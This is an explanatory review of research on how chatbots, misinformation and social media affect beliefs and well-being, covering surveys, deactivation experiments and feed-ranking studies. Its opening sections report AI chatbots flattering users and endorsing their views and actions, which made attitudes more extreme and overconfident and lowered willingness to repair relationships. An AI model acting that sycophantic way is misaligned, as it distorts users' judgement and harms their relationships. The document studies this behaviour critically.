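A newer concern is an echo chamber made up of only one person and a chatbot. Chatbots tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which researchers call sycophancy. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* compares such a chatbot to a mirror that reflects people's beliefs back at them, slightly amplified each time. On social media, someone else might object to those beliefs, but no one else is present in a private conversation with a chatbot.

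The way users phrase a question can also narrow a chatbot's answers. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) argues that the wording of a prompt can have the same effect as choosing a partisan newspaper, possibly without the user noticing. Someone who asks "Why are heat pumps a waste of money?" will probably get a list of reasons, and may mistake that list for a balanced assessment.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The Narrow Search Effect and How Broadening Search Promotes Belief Updating*, tested how online searches affect beliefs in 21 studies, with a total of 9,906 participants according to Price's *Journal Article* (2025), a library news summary. People tended to choose search terms that fitted what they already believed, and both Google and ChatGPT gave them narrow answers. Their beliefs changed less after these answers than after broader results. Scientific American reported that telling people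 their search terms were biased had only a small effect on their final opinions.

AI search may be worse than an ordinary search engine in this respect. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had participants research controversial essay questions with either a conversational AI tool or a conventional web search. One question was whether "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement, should receive federal funding. According to a summary in *ConSearcher* (2026), the AI tool could increase both selective exposure and opinion polarisation, and a tool biased towards the user's own view could make matters worse.

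*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, the largest study of agreeable political chatbots, reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. Short conversations with an agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbot and considered it unbiased, but they considered the challenging one highly biased. One-sided facts caused most of the change in attitudes, while validation explained why people enjoyed the conversation. A chatbot that offers no validation could therefore still make someone's views more extreme by presenting one-sided facts.

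*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reported weaker results from a smaller experiment. In it, 200 Americans discussed content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of four versions of the same chatbot. The discussions averaged only 3.4 exchanges.

| Instructions to the chatbot | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
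|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instructions | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Be gently agreeable | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Be strongly agreeable | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Which version of the chatbot people used made no significant difference to how often their opinions changed. The accurate chatbot lowered people's confidence more often than the ordinary one, but only in roughly 20 discussions against 5, out of about 150 per version (about 50 people with three discussions each). The agreeable versions did not strengthen opinions more often than the ordinary chatbot. One likely reason is that the ordinary chatbot was already agreeable. On three sets of two-choice test questions, it took the user's side 72–80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

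These results conflict with the larger experiments less than they may seem to. A count of changed opinions does not distinguish moves towards the middle from moves towards the extreme, and 200 people are too few to detect a small difference reliably. The four-day week may also be a less partisan topic than those in the larger experiments.

Sycophancy can affect private life as well as politics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. If people approved of 40 actions in every 100, the models would approve of about 60. In one experiment, described in the paper's 2025 version, participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to Naveed and Fain's summary, the agreeable chatbot left people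 more confident that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. A woman who has fallen out with her sister could be harmed more by such a conversation than by a one-sided answer about plastics. However, willingness to repair a relationship is not a measure of well-being.

Experiments like these show how an agreeable chatbot can affect people in one sitting, but not how many people live in an echo chamber made up of themselves and a chatbot. Finding that out would require a record of everything else the users read and everyone else they talk to. Nadia's reposts couldn't show whether she was in an echo chamber for the same reason.

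### Chatbots that present opposing views

A chatbot can also present opposing views that a person's friends don't. Leung and Urminsky built two chatbots on the same model, one that gave narrow answers and one that also gave the other side. People who used the broader one changed their beliefs more and rated its answers just as useful and relevant, according to PsyPost's *Scientists show how you’re unknowingly sealing yourself in an information bubble*.

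*Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which people discussed support for Ukraine with either a "depolarising" or a "confirming" version of GPT-4o. The depolarising version reduced ideological polarisation relative to the confirming one, and a weaker effect remained a month later. It worked only for some participants and did little to reduce dislike of the other side. Part of the difference between the groups may come from the confirming version pushing people further apart.

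In March 2026, the *Financial Times* columnist John Burn-Murdoch used tens of thousands of survey responses on policy and beliefs to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations. His column, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, reported that all of the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) objected to the research methods and called the analysis "at best, questionable".

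*DeliberationBench* (2026) compares 4,088 conversations between real people and chatbots with earlier deliberative polls, in which members of the public discuss policy questions in depth. About 44% of the chatbot users said the conversation had changed their views. The deliberative polls had brought the average Democrat and the average Republican closer together, but the researchers found no evidence that the chatbots did. Many people can change their views without the parties moving closer, for instance if both sides shift in the same direction.

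People may not choose a chatbot that challenges them. Naveed and Fain told the accurate version of their chatbot to remain respectful, but users rated it 3.66 out of 5 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly agreeable version. Users of Leung and Urminsky's broader chatbot did not have this complaint, perhaps because it added the other side of the question without telling them they were wrong.

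## Surveys linking misinformation and social media to well-being

People who say they have seen more misinformation tend to report more anxiety and depression. The clearest recent evidence is a survey of 2,867 people in the Czech Republic, which Moravec and colleagues conducted in January 2025 and published in September 2026. They questioned each person only once, so the survey can't show whether the misinformation or the distress came first.

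### The Czech study

Participants completed the GAD-7 and PHQ-9 scales. They also rated how exposed they had been over the past month to deliberately spread false or manipulative information in the media, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very). Only 18% chose 3 or 4, but more than two thirds thought false information on the internet was a serious problem. This fits the common belief that misinformation mostly fools other people.

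In all three age groups, people who reported more exposure had higher anxiety and depression scores. The paper gives each link as a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. For anxiety at ages 16–39 the coefficient is 0.159, so each step up the exposure scale multiplies the expected score by

e^0.159 ≈ 1.17.

The average anxiety score in this group was 5.35, so one step goes with about 5.35 × 0.17 ≈ 0.9 extra points out of 21. The plausible range is roughly 0.4 to 1.5 points. The same calculation gives these results for the other groups:

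| Age | Average exposure rating (1–4) | Average anxiety score | Extra anxiety points per step | Extra depression points per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–39 | 1.80 | 5.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 40–64 | 1.87 | 3.72 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 65–90 | 1.94 | 2.56 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Differences between the extremes of exposure are larger. Among young people who consider disinformation quite a serious problem, the model predicts an anxiety score of about 4.5 for those who report no exposure and about 7.2, which is in the mild band, for those who feel very exposed. Only 105 people of any age said they were very exposed, so the higher prediction relies on few cases.

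The pattern reverses between age groups. The youngest people reported the least exposure and the most anxiety, while the oldest reported the most exposure and the least anxiety. This doesn't cancel out the link within each group, because young and old people differ in many other ways, but it does show that other influences on anxiety can outweigh perceived exposure.

Moravec and colleagues also asked how believable people found 11 claims. Eight were false claims that had spread on social networks in late 2024, and three were true reports from the Czech News Agency. The researchers tested each claim separately in each age group, which made 33 tests for anxiety and 33 for depression. In 66 tests, about three would probably reach the usual threshold for significance by luck alone, so the researchers applied a stricter one. After this correction, 20 of the tests for anxiety and 17 of those for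 depression were still significant. These totals combine two different findings:

| Outcome | Tests in which belief in a false claim went with more symptoms | Tests in which belief in a true report went with fewer symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 18 of 24 | 2 of 9 |
| Depression | 15 of 24 | 2 of 9 |

All the significant results went in the same direction. Anxious people didn't find the true reports more believable, so they weren't just readier to believe anything they read.

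Belief in a false claim could go with anxiety even when the claim gave people little reason to worry. At ages 16–39, each step of belief that Prague had renamed Bethlehem Square after the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, went with about 1.1 extra points of anxiety. The figure was 0.7 for a claim that could worry a family, that the government wanted to make relatives pay for elderly people's places in care homes, though the difference could be due to chance. The supposed renaming is unlikely to have caused the anxiety itself. People who believed it may have distrusted the government or had little contact with reliable news, and either could go with anxiety for other reasons.

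Participants read each claim as a short statement without a source or picture, and may never have seen it before. Their answers therefore measure belief, not exposure. The exposure question measures only how much exposure they think they have had.

### Three explanations for the link

Moravec and colleagues describe three explanations that fit their results. One is that misinformation distresses people. A pensioner who reads about the invented care charges might spend the evening searching for details, find more alarming posts and go to bed worried.

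Another possible explanation for the link is reverse causation, in which distress leads people to report more exposure to misinformation. Suppose the same ten false posts appear in the feeds of an anxious woman and her calm neighbour over a month. If she notices six of them and he notices three, she will report twice as much exposure. Her anxiety may also lead her to look for alarming posts, which would increase her actual exposure.

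The remaining possibility is that something else causes both. Someone whose chronic back pain keeps them awake might score points on the PHQ-9 for poor sleep and tiredness, and also spend those hours scrolling through rumours. Moravec and colleagues did not adjust for sex, education, employment or place of residence, so any of these could account for part of the link.

All three could operate at once, and it is unclear from earlier research how much each contributes. Moravec and colleagues cite a study of several countries in which belief in disinformation and conspiracy theories was associated with depression but, in most places, not strongly with anxiety. In the Czech data, the link with anxiety was slightly more consistent than the link with depression.

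Surveying the same people repeatedly would help show whether misinformation makes people anxious. If two people were equally anxious in January, and the one who saw more misinformation was more anxious by June, it would be less likely that anxiety had led that person to the misinformation. Something else could still have caused both, such as back pain that started in March.

### Twitter users who shared falsehoods about Covid-19

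In *Examining the impact of sharing COVID-19 misinformation online on mental health*, Verma, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2022) followed Twitter users over time, analysing posts from January 2019 to July 2020. They used software to identify false claims, such as that 5G phone masts spread the virus or that gargling with warm water prevented infection. They compared 1,288 users who had shared at least five posts containing false claims with 31,002 who had shared none.

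These two groups probably differed before the pandemic, so the researchers matched them. They used each user's earlier anxiety, Twitter activity and language use to estimate how likely that user was to share misinformation, then compared sharers with non-sharers who had a similar likelihood. A sharer's "before" period ended on the day of their first false post. Non-sharers had no such day, so the researchers gave them substitute dates spread over the calendar in the same way. This prevented the general rise in anxiety during early 2020 from distorting the comparison.

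A second program scored the anxiety in each user's posts from 0 to 1. The researchers calculated the effect of sharing as

(rise among sharers − rise among similar non-sharers) / rise among similar non-sharers.

The result was about 2, which means that the extra rise among sharers was about twice the whole rise among non-sharers. If the non-sharers' score went up by 0.01, the sharers' went up by about 0.03.

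The size of the effect depended heavily on how many false posts someone had to share to count as a sharer:

| Minimum number of false posts | Extra rise, relative to non-sharers' rise | Sharers' rise if non-sharers rose by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.08 | 0.021 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 4.64 | 0.056 |

This gradient would appear if misinformation caused anxiety, since more misinformation would do more harm. It would also appear if the people most frightened by the pandemic posted most about it and so shared the most rumours.

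However, two users who were equally likely to share misinformation in February 2020 would no longer be comparable if one user's mother went into hospital with Covid-19 in March. That user might share supposed cures out of worry, and Verma and colleagues would then attribute the anxiety to the sharing. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured causes like this.

Their measure of anxiety is also indirect. A computer program may classify a user's repeated posts that the virus is a biological weapon as anxious, even if the user feels calm or is pleased to know something that others don't. Sharing is an imperfect measure of exposure too, because many people see false posts and never repost them.

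Verma and colleagues suggest a vicious cycle in which anxious people are more likely to believe and share rumours, which makes them even more anxious. Earlier studies support the first half, and the Verma study is evidence for the second, but it didn't test the whole cycle in the same people.

### The fall in young people's happiness

Research on social media as a whole covers many more people and countries, but it usually measures time online rather than what people saw. According to the press release for the *World Happiness Report 2026*, young people's life evaluations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand fell by almost one point out of 10 "over the past decade" (Helliwell and colleagues). The underlying chapter reports a fall of 0.86 points for under-25s over a longer period, from 2006–2010 to 2023–2025. Under-25s became happier in 85 of 136 countries.

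Social media use can't explain this difference on its own, because it became nearly universal among young people in regions with very different trends. Helliwell and colleagues made the comparison below with slightly different periods:

| Region | Change in under-25s' life evaluations, 2006–2011 to 2020–2025 | Under-25s who used social media in the past 30 days, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand | −0.81 | 95.5% |
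| United Kingdom and Ireland | −0.42 | 99.7% |
| Western Europe, including the United Kingdom and Ireland | −0.31 | 96.0% |
| Latin America | +0.26 | 90.3% |

Young people's well-being fell most in English-speaking countries. In the United States and Canada together it fell by 0.98 points, two and a half times as much as in the United Kingdom and Ireland. People in all four countries can read the same English-language posts, so English-language content, including any misinformation in it, may not fully explain the falls. Language or culture may still play some part, since young people's well-being fell less in mostly French-speaking Quebec than in the rest of Canada.

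Between the two periods, the share of under-25s who had felt sad for much of the previous day rose from 15% to 25% in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but only from 14% to 17% in Western Europe. It stayed at 19% in Latin America. Anger became slightly less common in all three regions, whereas one might expect it to have increased if divisive posts were a main cause of young people's unhappiness.

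Data on time online come mainly from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. In 47 countries, life satisfaction was highest among those who used social media for less than an hour a day. Girls in Western Europe who used it for more than seven hours rated their lives almost a point lower than these light users. For boys the gap was almost half a point in Western Europe and close to zero in most other countries.

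Reverse causation is a problem here too. Helliwell and colleagues note that unhappy teenagers may turn to social media because they lack friends or activities offline. Accounting for this would probably make the decline in life satisfaction at high levels of use less steep.

### The case for harm and the case for caution

Helliwell and colleagues, the report's editors, invited two leading critics of social media, Jonathan Haidt and Zachary Rausch, to present their case in chapter 3. Haidt and Rausch argue that social media isn't safe for adolescents and that its spread in the early 2010s probably contributed substantially to the later rise in mental illness. They ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, in which the more probable side wins, because they believe wrongly declaring social media safe would do far more damage than making teenagers wait until 16 for an account.

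Some of the evidence addresses reverse causation directly. In a large group of American children followed for several years, increases in social media use predicted later depression. Another analysis of the same group found that earlier depressive symptoms did not predict later social media use. However, a study of younger children's screen time found prediction in both directions.

Haidt and Rausch also cite natural experiments, in which outside events change people's internet use. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived, especially among young people. A person's depression doesn't determine when broadband reaches their town, so this evidence is less vulnerable to reverse causation. But besides social media, broadband gives people access to games, pornography and online shopping, and it can keep them up late,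 so these studies can't show how much of the harm came from false posts.

Their other evidence includes leaked company research and randomised trials in which people cut down their social media use. They also argue that studies of individuals miss harm to whole groups. In a 2023 study, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month, but they were willing to pay to have most students, including themselves, give it up.

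To show the scale of the damage, Haidt and Rausch multiply rates of harm by the estimated 39 million American adolescents who use social media. Some of the results are rough. An internal Instagram survey found that 13% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. Haidt and Rausch apply this rate to everyone from 10 to 19 and arrive at 5.7 million victims a week, although 13% of 39 million is about 5.1 million. The number would be alarming even if it were half as large, but it measures harassment, not misinformation.

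In chapter 4 of the same report, Sophie Lloyd-Hurwitz and Andrew Przybylski urge caution about official summaries of the research. They compared three prominent American reports from 2023 and 2024. The Surgeon General's Office favoured further limits on children's access to social media, while the National Academies of Sciences concluded that the evidence didn't support causal claims about the whole population. The three reports cited similar types of research, but less than 1% of their sources overlapped. They also differed in how accurately they cited studies and how openly they discussed limitations.

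The official reports are based on largely different studies, so their agreement or disagreement doesn't establish what the research as a whole shows. This difference in sources doesn't show that social media is harmless, and it doesn't directly answer Haidt and Rausch's evidence.

A comparison with school belonging, a measure of how far students feel they fit in at school, gives a stronger reason to doubt that social media is the main cause. Helliwell and colleagues found that, among girls in the United Kingdom and Ireland, moving from low belonging (the 10th percentile) to high belonging (the 90th) was associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from heavy to light social media use. Across all 47 countries, the gain was six times as large.

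The comparison may overstate the importance of belonging. A girl who feels miserable on the day of the survey may rate both her school and her life badly, but her mood is less likely to change how many hours she reports spending online. Social media could also reduce belonging, for example if classmates exclude someone from a group chat, and the comparison would then attribute part of social media's harm to school. Even so, a difference of four to six times is large enough that a policy aimed only at screen time could miss much of what matters to teenagers.

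In another chapter, Ozkok, Rosborough and Malloy tried to estimate how internet use affects well-being among European adults and teenagers. They used differences in local internet speed, reasoning that faster connections lead people to go online more, but that people's unhappiness doesn't affect local speeds. In 30 countries between 2016 and 2024, the estimated effect of internet use on well-being was strongly negative for Generation Z (born from 1997), near zero for Generation X (born roughly from 1965 to 1980) and slightly positive for baby boomers. The method assumes that internet speed affects well-being only through internet use, which may not hold if faster areas are also richer or more urban.

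Their work is relevant to misinformation because they also examined trust. Trust in other people and in institutions fell most among Generation Z and among women born from 1981 to 1996. False posts might have contributed to that decline, but so might expensive housing, the pandemic or accurate reporting about dishonest politicians.

### Misinformation, time online and AI

None of these studies isolates AI-made content, and only two measure misinformation at all:

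| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Misinformation? | AI-made content separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and colleagues | Perceived exposure to disinformation, and belief in 11 claims | Yes | No |
| Verma and colleagues | Sharing of posts that software classed as false | Yes | No |
| Helliwell and colleagues, Gallup data | Internet access by phone, and any recent social media use | No | No |
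| Helliwell and colleagues, PISA data | Hours spent on seven internet activities | No | No |
| Haidt and Rausch | Mostly hours of use, with some direct harms such as bullying | No | No |

Haidt and Rausch list deepfakes among direct harms but don't estimate how many adolescents they affect. Verma and colleagues' data end more than two years before the release of ChatGPT. Young people's life evaluations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand were falling before 2020, so the recent surge in AI-made content can't have started the decline, though it might have made it worse.

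Comparing platforms offers a rough check on whether misinformation is the main reason social media use is sometimes associated with lower well-being. Helliwell and colleagues report that in a 2021 survey of about 31,000 people in Mexico, more frequent use of WhatsApp and Facebook was associated with higher life satisfaction, while use of X, Instagram and TikTok was generally associated with more negative emotions and more mental health problems.

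If misinformation were the main reason, the platforms with the most of it should have the worst well-being results. TikTok fits, since a quarter of the posts in Science Feedback's European samples were false. But Facebook had better results than Instagram, even though its share of false posts was almost twice as high. This comparison combines different countries and years, and Science Feedback did not cover WhatsApp. The pattern fits better with Helliwell and colleagues' explanation that people mainly use Facebook and WhatsApp to keep in touch with people they know, while the other three platforms mostly show them content chosen by an algorithm.

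### Avoiding the news and ignoring advice

Some people avoid distressing information. In the Reuters Institute's surveys, the share who sometimes or often avoid the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 42% in 2026. The most common reason in the 2025 survey was that news was bad for their mood. Others said that there was too much news, that too much of it was about war and politics, or that they could do nothing about what they learned.

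Most of these complaints also apply to true news. An accurate report about a bombed hospital can upset people, and a perfect misinformation filter would not remove it. News avoidance is therefore good evidence that many people find news upsetting, but not that misinformation is the reason. News avoidance also began to rise well before AI-made videos were common.

PISA provides only weak evidence on whether avoiding the news makes people happier. Among the 15-year-olds surveyed, life satisfaction was highest at one to three hours a day of news, learning, communication and creating content combined. Because these activities were grouped together, the effect of news alone is unclear, and the finding is of little use for understanding adults. A person who stops following the news will see fewer fake videos, but may also miss a genuine warning about contaminated tap water.

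Misinformation can affect health through behaviour even when it causes no distress. Verma and colleagues cite a spike in reports of accidental poisoning in the United States in 2020, after public claims that injecting disinfectant might treat Covid-19. A survey of anxiety could miss this kind of harm, because someone who drinks a supposed cure may feel hopeful until it makes them ill.

Feeling misinformed may also change behaviour. Research cited by Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues found that people who felt misled about Covid-19 were less likely to follow health guidance. Reverse causation could explain part of this link too, because some of these people may have disliked the rules from the start and called the guidance misleading for that reason.

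## Experiments that change how people use social media

Randomised experiments are less vulnerable to reverse causation than surveys, and researchers have run them on Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and X. People who left or cut back often felt slightly better, but there is little evidence that seeing less misinformation was the reason.

### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

Allcott and colleagues ran the largest deactivation experiment before the November 2020 US presidential election. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, placed invitations at the top of users' feeds. The main sample was 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform and were willing to leave it for $25 a week. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week.

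The experiment therefore compares six weeks away with one week, rather than with no break at all. Both groups knew they were in a study about leaving social media, and both deactivated an account. If the comparison group had carried on as usual, the people who left might have reported feeling better partly because they thought the researchers expected it. But the experiment measures only the effect of five extra weeks. If most of the benefit comes in the first few days and lasts after people return, both groups would have it and the comparison would not show it.

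Meta could see who logged in, so the researchers did not have to rely on self-reports. During the five extra weeks, about 90% of the comparison group used the platform on a given day, compared with 15–20% of those who had agreed to stay off it. Allcott and colleagues adjusted for these lapses, so their estimates are for staying off completely. Without the adjustment, the Facebook effect would be about 0.05 SD instead of 0.06 SD.

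After the election, the researchers combined participants' answers about happiness, depression and anxiety into an index of emotional state:

| Improvement after six weeks away, compared with one | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional index | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| Happiness | 0.064 SD | 0.044 SD |
| Depression | 0.039 SD | 0.026 SD |
| Anxiety | 0.028 SD | 0.024 SD |
| P value for the index | Below 0.001 | 0.016 |
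| Q value for the index, allowing for 61 outcomes | 0.002 | 0.139 |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if leaving had no effect. For Instagram it is 1.6%, which would normally count as significant. But the same experiment tested 61 outcomes, most of them political, and the q value corrects for that. Instagram's q value of 0.139 means that about 14% of results at least as strong as this one are expected to be false positives. The Facebook result easily passes this stricter test, but the Instagram result does not. The effects on anxiety were too small to distinguish from zero on either platform.

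The groups that benefited most may have differed between the two platforms. Leaving Facebook helped people aged 35 and over more than younger users. On Instagram, the largest improvement was among women aged 18–24 (0.111 SD), more than double the estimate for any other group. This fits public worries about Instagram and young women, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance. The Instagram effect was significant for young women (p = 0.002), but the differences between the four groups of men and women were not quite significant (p = 0.062), so the experiment doesn't firmly establish that young women benefit more than others.

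Allcott and colleagues use several comparisons to show how large the effects are. Republicans in the sample scored 0.48 SD higher on the index than Democrats with similar characteristics. The comparison group's emotional state was 0.07–0.09 SD worse around the election than before it or in December, so leaving either platform offset more than half of a typical participant's decline around the election. For Americans aged 18–24, a measure of psychological distress worsened by 0.37 SD between 2008 and 2022. The Instagram effect in that age group is about 17% as large, but this doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because a few weeks away from an app can't show the effect of everyone else adopting it over 15 years.

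### The 2018 experiment and the critics

The 2020 study built on an experiment that two of its lead researchers had run on Facebook with 1,637 participants before the 2018 midterm elections. The improvement in well-being was somewhat larger in the earlier experiment, and participants reported spending much of their freed-up time offline. In 2020, however, the researchers tracked phone use for more than a quarter of the sample and found that people who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram used it for 20 fewer minutes a day and spent all of that time on other apps.

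Across seven earlier experiments, including the one from 2018, the average improvement was 0.11 SD, nearly twice the 2020 Facebook result. The biggest effect, 0.47 SD, came from a study of only 140 people. A small study can reach statistical significance only if its estimated effect is large, and journals may be more likely to publish significant results. The lower figures from 2020 are probably more accurate for most adult users.

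Some critics consider even these figures meaningless. In Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, the psychologist Christopher Ferguson argues that effects below 0.21 SD can't be reliably distinguished from statistical noise, and that people would notice a change in everyday life only if the effect reached about 0.41 SD. He adds that the three questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that we can learn little about ordinary use from the weeks before a presidential election.

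The Facebook result is unlikely to be noise, because with nearly 18,000 people completing the study, chance would very rarely produce a difference of 0.06 SD. Bias is a more serious worry, because a large sample doesn't remove it. Participants all knew what the experiment was about, and if only a few in every hundred gave a slightly more cheerful answer because they had just earned $150 for giving up Facebook, that would produce much the same result. The week the comparison group spent away reduces this risk, but Allcott and colleagues acknowledge they can't rule it out.

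Ferguson is right that the results don't show fewer cases of depression. They also come from an unusual group. Only about 1 in 500 of the Facebook users Meta invited ended up in the main sample, and people unwilling to give up Facebook for a week would have declined. Reason points out that eight of the 27 researchers worked for Meta, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and text, and Meta could not block publication.

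### Fewer rumours on WhatsApp

None of this shows whether people felt better because they saw less misinformation. An experiment in Brazil, reported in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds* (Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing that. It included more than 700 WhatsApp users and took place before the 2022 presidential election. WhatsApp has no news feed, and rumours spread when people forward them from chat to chat, usually as pictures, videos or voice recordings. For three weeks, a randomly chosen group turned off automatic downloads of these files and agreed not to open them, but could still read text messages.

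A few days after the election, these participants recalled seeing fewer of the widely circulated false rumours. The difference was 0.38 SD, more than six times the effect of leaving Facebook on mood. They also recalled less true news, but the drop was much smaller. On average, they were no better at judging whether the rumours were true. Neither political polarisation nor well-being changed detectably.

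The average effect on belief combines two opposite results. People who had received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at identifying false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse, perhaps because they had lost one of their few sources of political news.

The result for well-being is less conclusive than it may appear, because a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. If the two groups had about 350 people each, the margin of error for a difference between them would be roughly

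1.96 × √(1/350 + 1/350) ≈ 0.15 SD.

An improvement of 0.06 SD, like the one from leaving Facebook, would fall within that margin. The experiment is good evidence that three weeks with fewer rumours didn't make Brazilians much happier, but they could still have become slightly happier.

Majumdar, Ventura and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Usage During Elections*, tested the same idea on a larger scale before the 2024 elections in India, South Africa and Brazil. The final sample had 2,220 participants. Some avoided pictures, videos and audio for four weeks, as in the earlier study. Others limited their total time on WhatsApp, to 10 minutes a day according to the abstract and 5 minutes according to the researchers' slides. The comparison group changed its habits for only three days.

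The researchers showed participants four true headlines and four false ones, and asked which they had seen before and which they believed. People who had cut back recalled fewer false headlines, but also fewer true ones. They also reported fewer uncivil political discussions. As in 2022, they were no better at telling true from false, and their political attitudes stayed the same. Unlike in 2022, they reported being happier and less anxious, particularly if they had replaced WhatsApp with offline activities.

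### Misinformation or time

The two WhatsApp studies suggest that how people spend their time may affect their mood more than how many falsehoods they see. Both reduced exposure to misinformation, but well-being improved only in the one where some participants also cut their total use. Other differences between the studies could also explain this result. The later study was about three times as large and lasted a week longer, so it could detect smaller effects, and it covered different countries and elections.

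The link with offline activity may also not be causal, because participants were randomly assigned to cut back on WhatsApp but chose what to do instead. Those who spent the extra hour playing football may have had more friends or better health to begin with.

Experiments on phone use in general support the idea that time matters. In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention* (Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues, 2025), participants blocked the internet on their phones for two weeks. Their well-being and mental health improved, and according to Healio's *Blocking internet on mobile devices improves well-being, mental health* (2025), they spent more time socialising in person. Participants who did not fully comply also improved, but by less. In another experiment, *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?* (2024), people who restricted all digital media benefited,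 while those who restricted only social media saw few benefits and some drawbacks.

| Experiment | Effect on misinformation seen | Effect on use of time | Effect on well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, Brazil, 2022 | Recall of rumours fell by 0.38 SD | Not a target of the experiment | None detected |
| WhatsApp, three countries, 2024 | Recall of rumours fell | Less WhatsApp, more offline activity | Improved |
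| Facebook, United States, 2020 | Unknown | 9 minutes a day less on phone apps | Improved by 0.060 SD |
| Instagram, United States, 2020 | Unknown | No change in total time on phone apps | Improved by 0.041 SD, but not significant after correction |
| Blocking mobile internet | Unknown | More time with people in person | Improved |

The Instagram result is hard to explain by time offline alone. If the improvement was real, it happened even though people replaced Instagram with other apps. Allcott and colleagues conclude that using Facebook or Instagram must differ in some way from using the alternatives. For example, a young woman who watches cookery videos instead of looking at richer classmates' holiday photographs may feel better without spending more time offline.

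Misinformation could be part of that difference, but evidence from 2020 counts against a large role for political falsehoods. Leaving Facebook or Instagram did not help politically engaged people significantly more than others, and the number of political pages a person followed on Facebook made no clear difference. Politics also made up only about 6% of what Americans viewed on Facebook that year. False health claims and scams could still have mattered, but people who left Facebook spent more time on YouTube, TikTok and Twitter, where they could also see falsehoods.

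*Testing the causal impact of social media reduction around the globe*, by Robertson, Barrie and colleagues, describes a larger planned experiment in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries would cut their social media use for two weeks. It should show whether the effects differ between rich and poor countries. To test the effect of misinformation itself, researchers would need to remove false posts from people's feeds without changing their total time online.

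### Changing what people see

Some experiments keep people on a platform but change their feeds. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta tested whether showing Facebook users less content from their own side would make them less hostile to the other side. Nyhan and colleagues published the results in 2023. According to *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), there was no evidence that seeing like-minded sources affected polarisation or political attitudes. Replacing Facebook's and Instagram's algorithms with chronological feeds made no detectable difference either.

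Piccardi and colleagues suspected that hostility matters more than agreement. To a Democrat, another Democrat's post about bus fares is like-minded but harmless, whereas one that calls all Republicans traitors might make the reader dislike Republicans. They therefore wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's feeds on X. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and biased evaluation of facts, and posts with at least four counted as hostile.

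In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment. Their feeds stayed the same for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added more for others, while comparison groups kept their usual feeds. Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 would normally have been hostile. Moving these posts down cut exposure by 91%, to one or two a day, while adding posts raised it by 23%, to about 21. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that the team had removed no posts, partly to avoid concerns about censorship. Almost three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

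People rated their feelings towards the other party on a thermometer from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that each change is about as large as the shift in American partisan feeling over three years. But the estimates are imprecise. The plausible range for the warming is 0.2 to 4.1 degrees, so the true effect could be trivial or nearly twice as large as the estimate.

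The effects on mood were immediate but brief. In short surveys inside the feed, people rated how angry or sad they felt at that moment, also from 0 to 100. Anger was 5.1 points lower and sadness 3.7 lower with fewer hostile posts, while anger was 5.1 points higher and sadness 4.4 higher with more of them. Calmness and excitement did not change. After the experiment, the researchers asked about emotions over the whole week of reading social media and found no significant differences.

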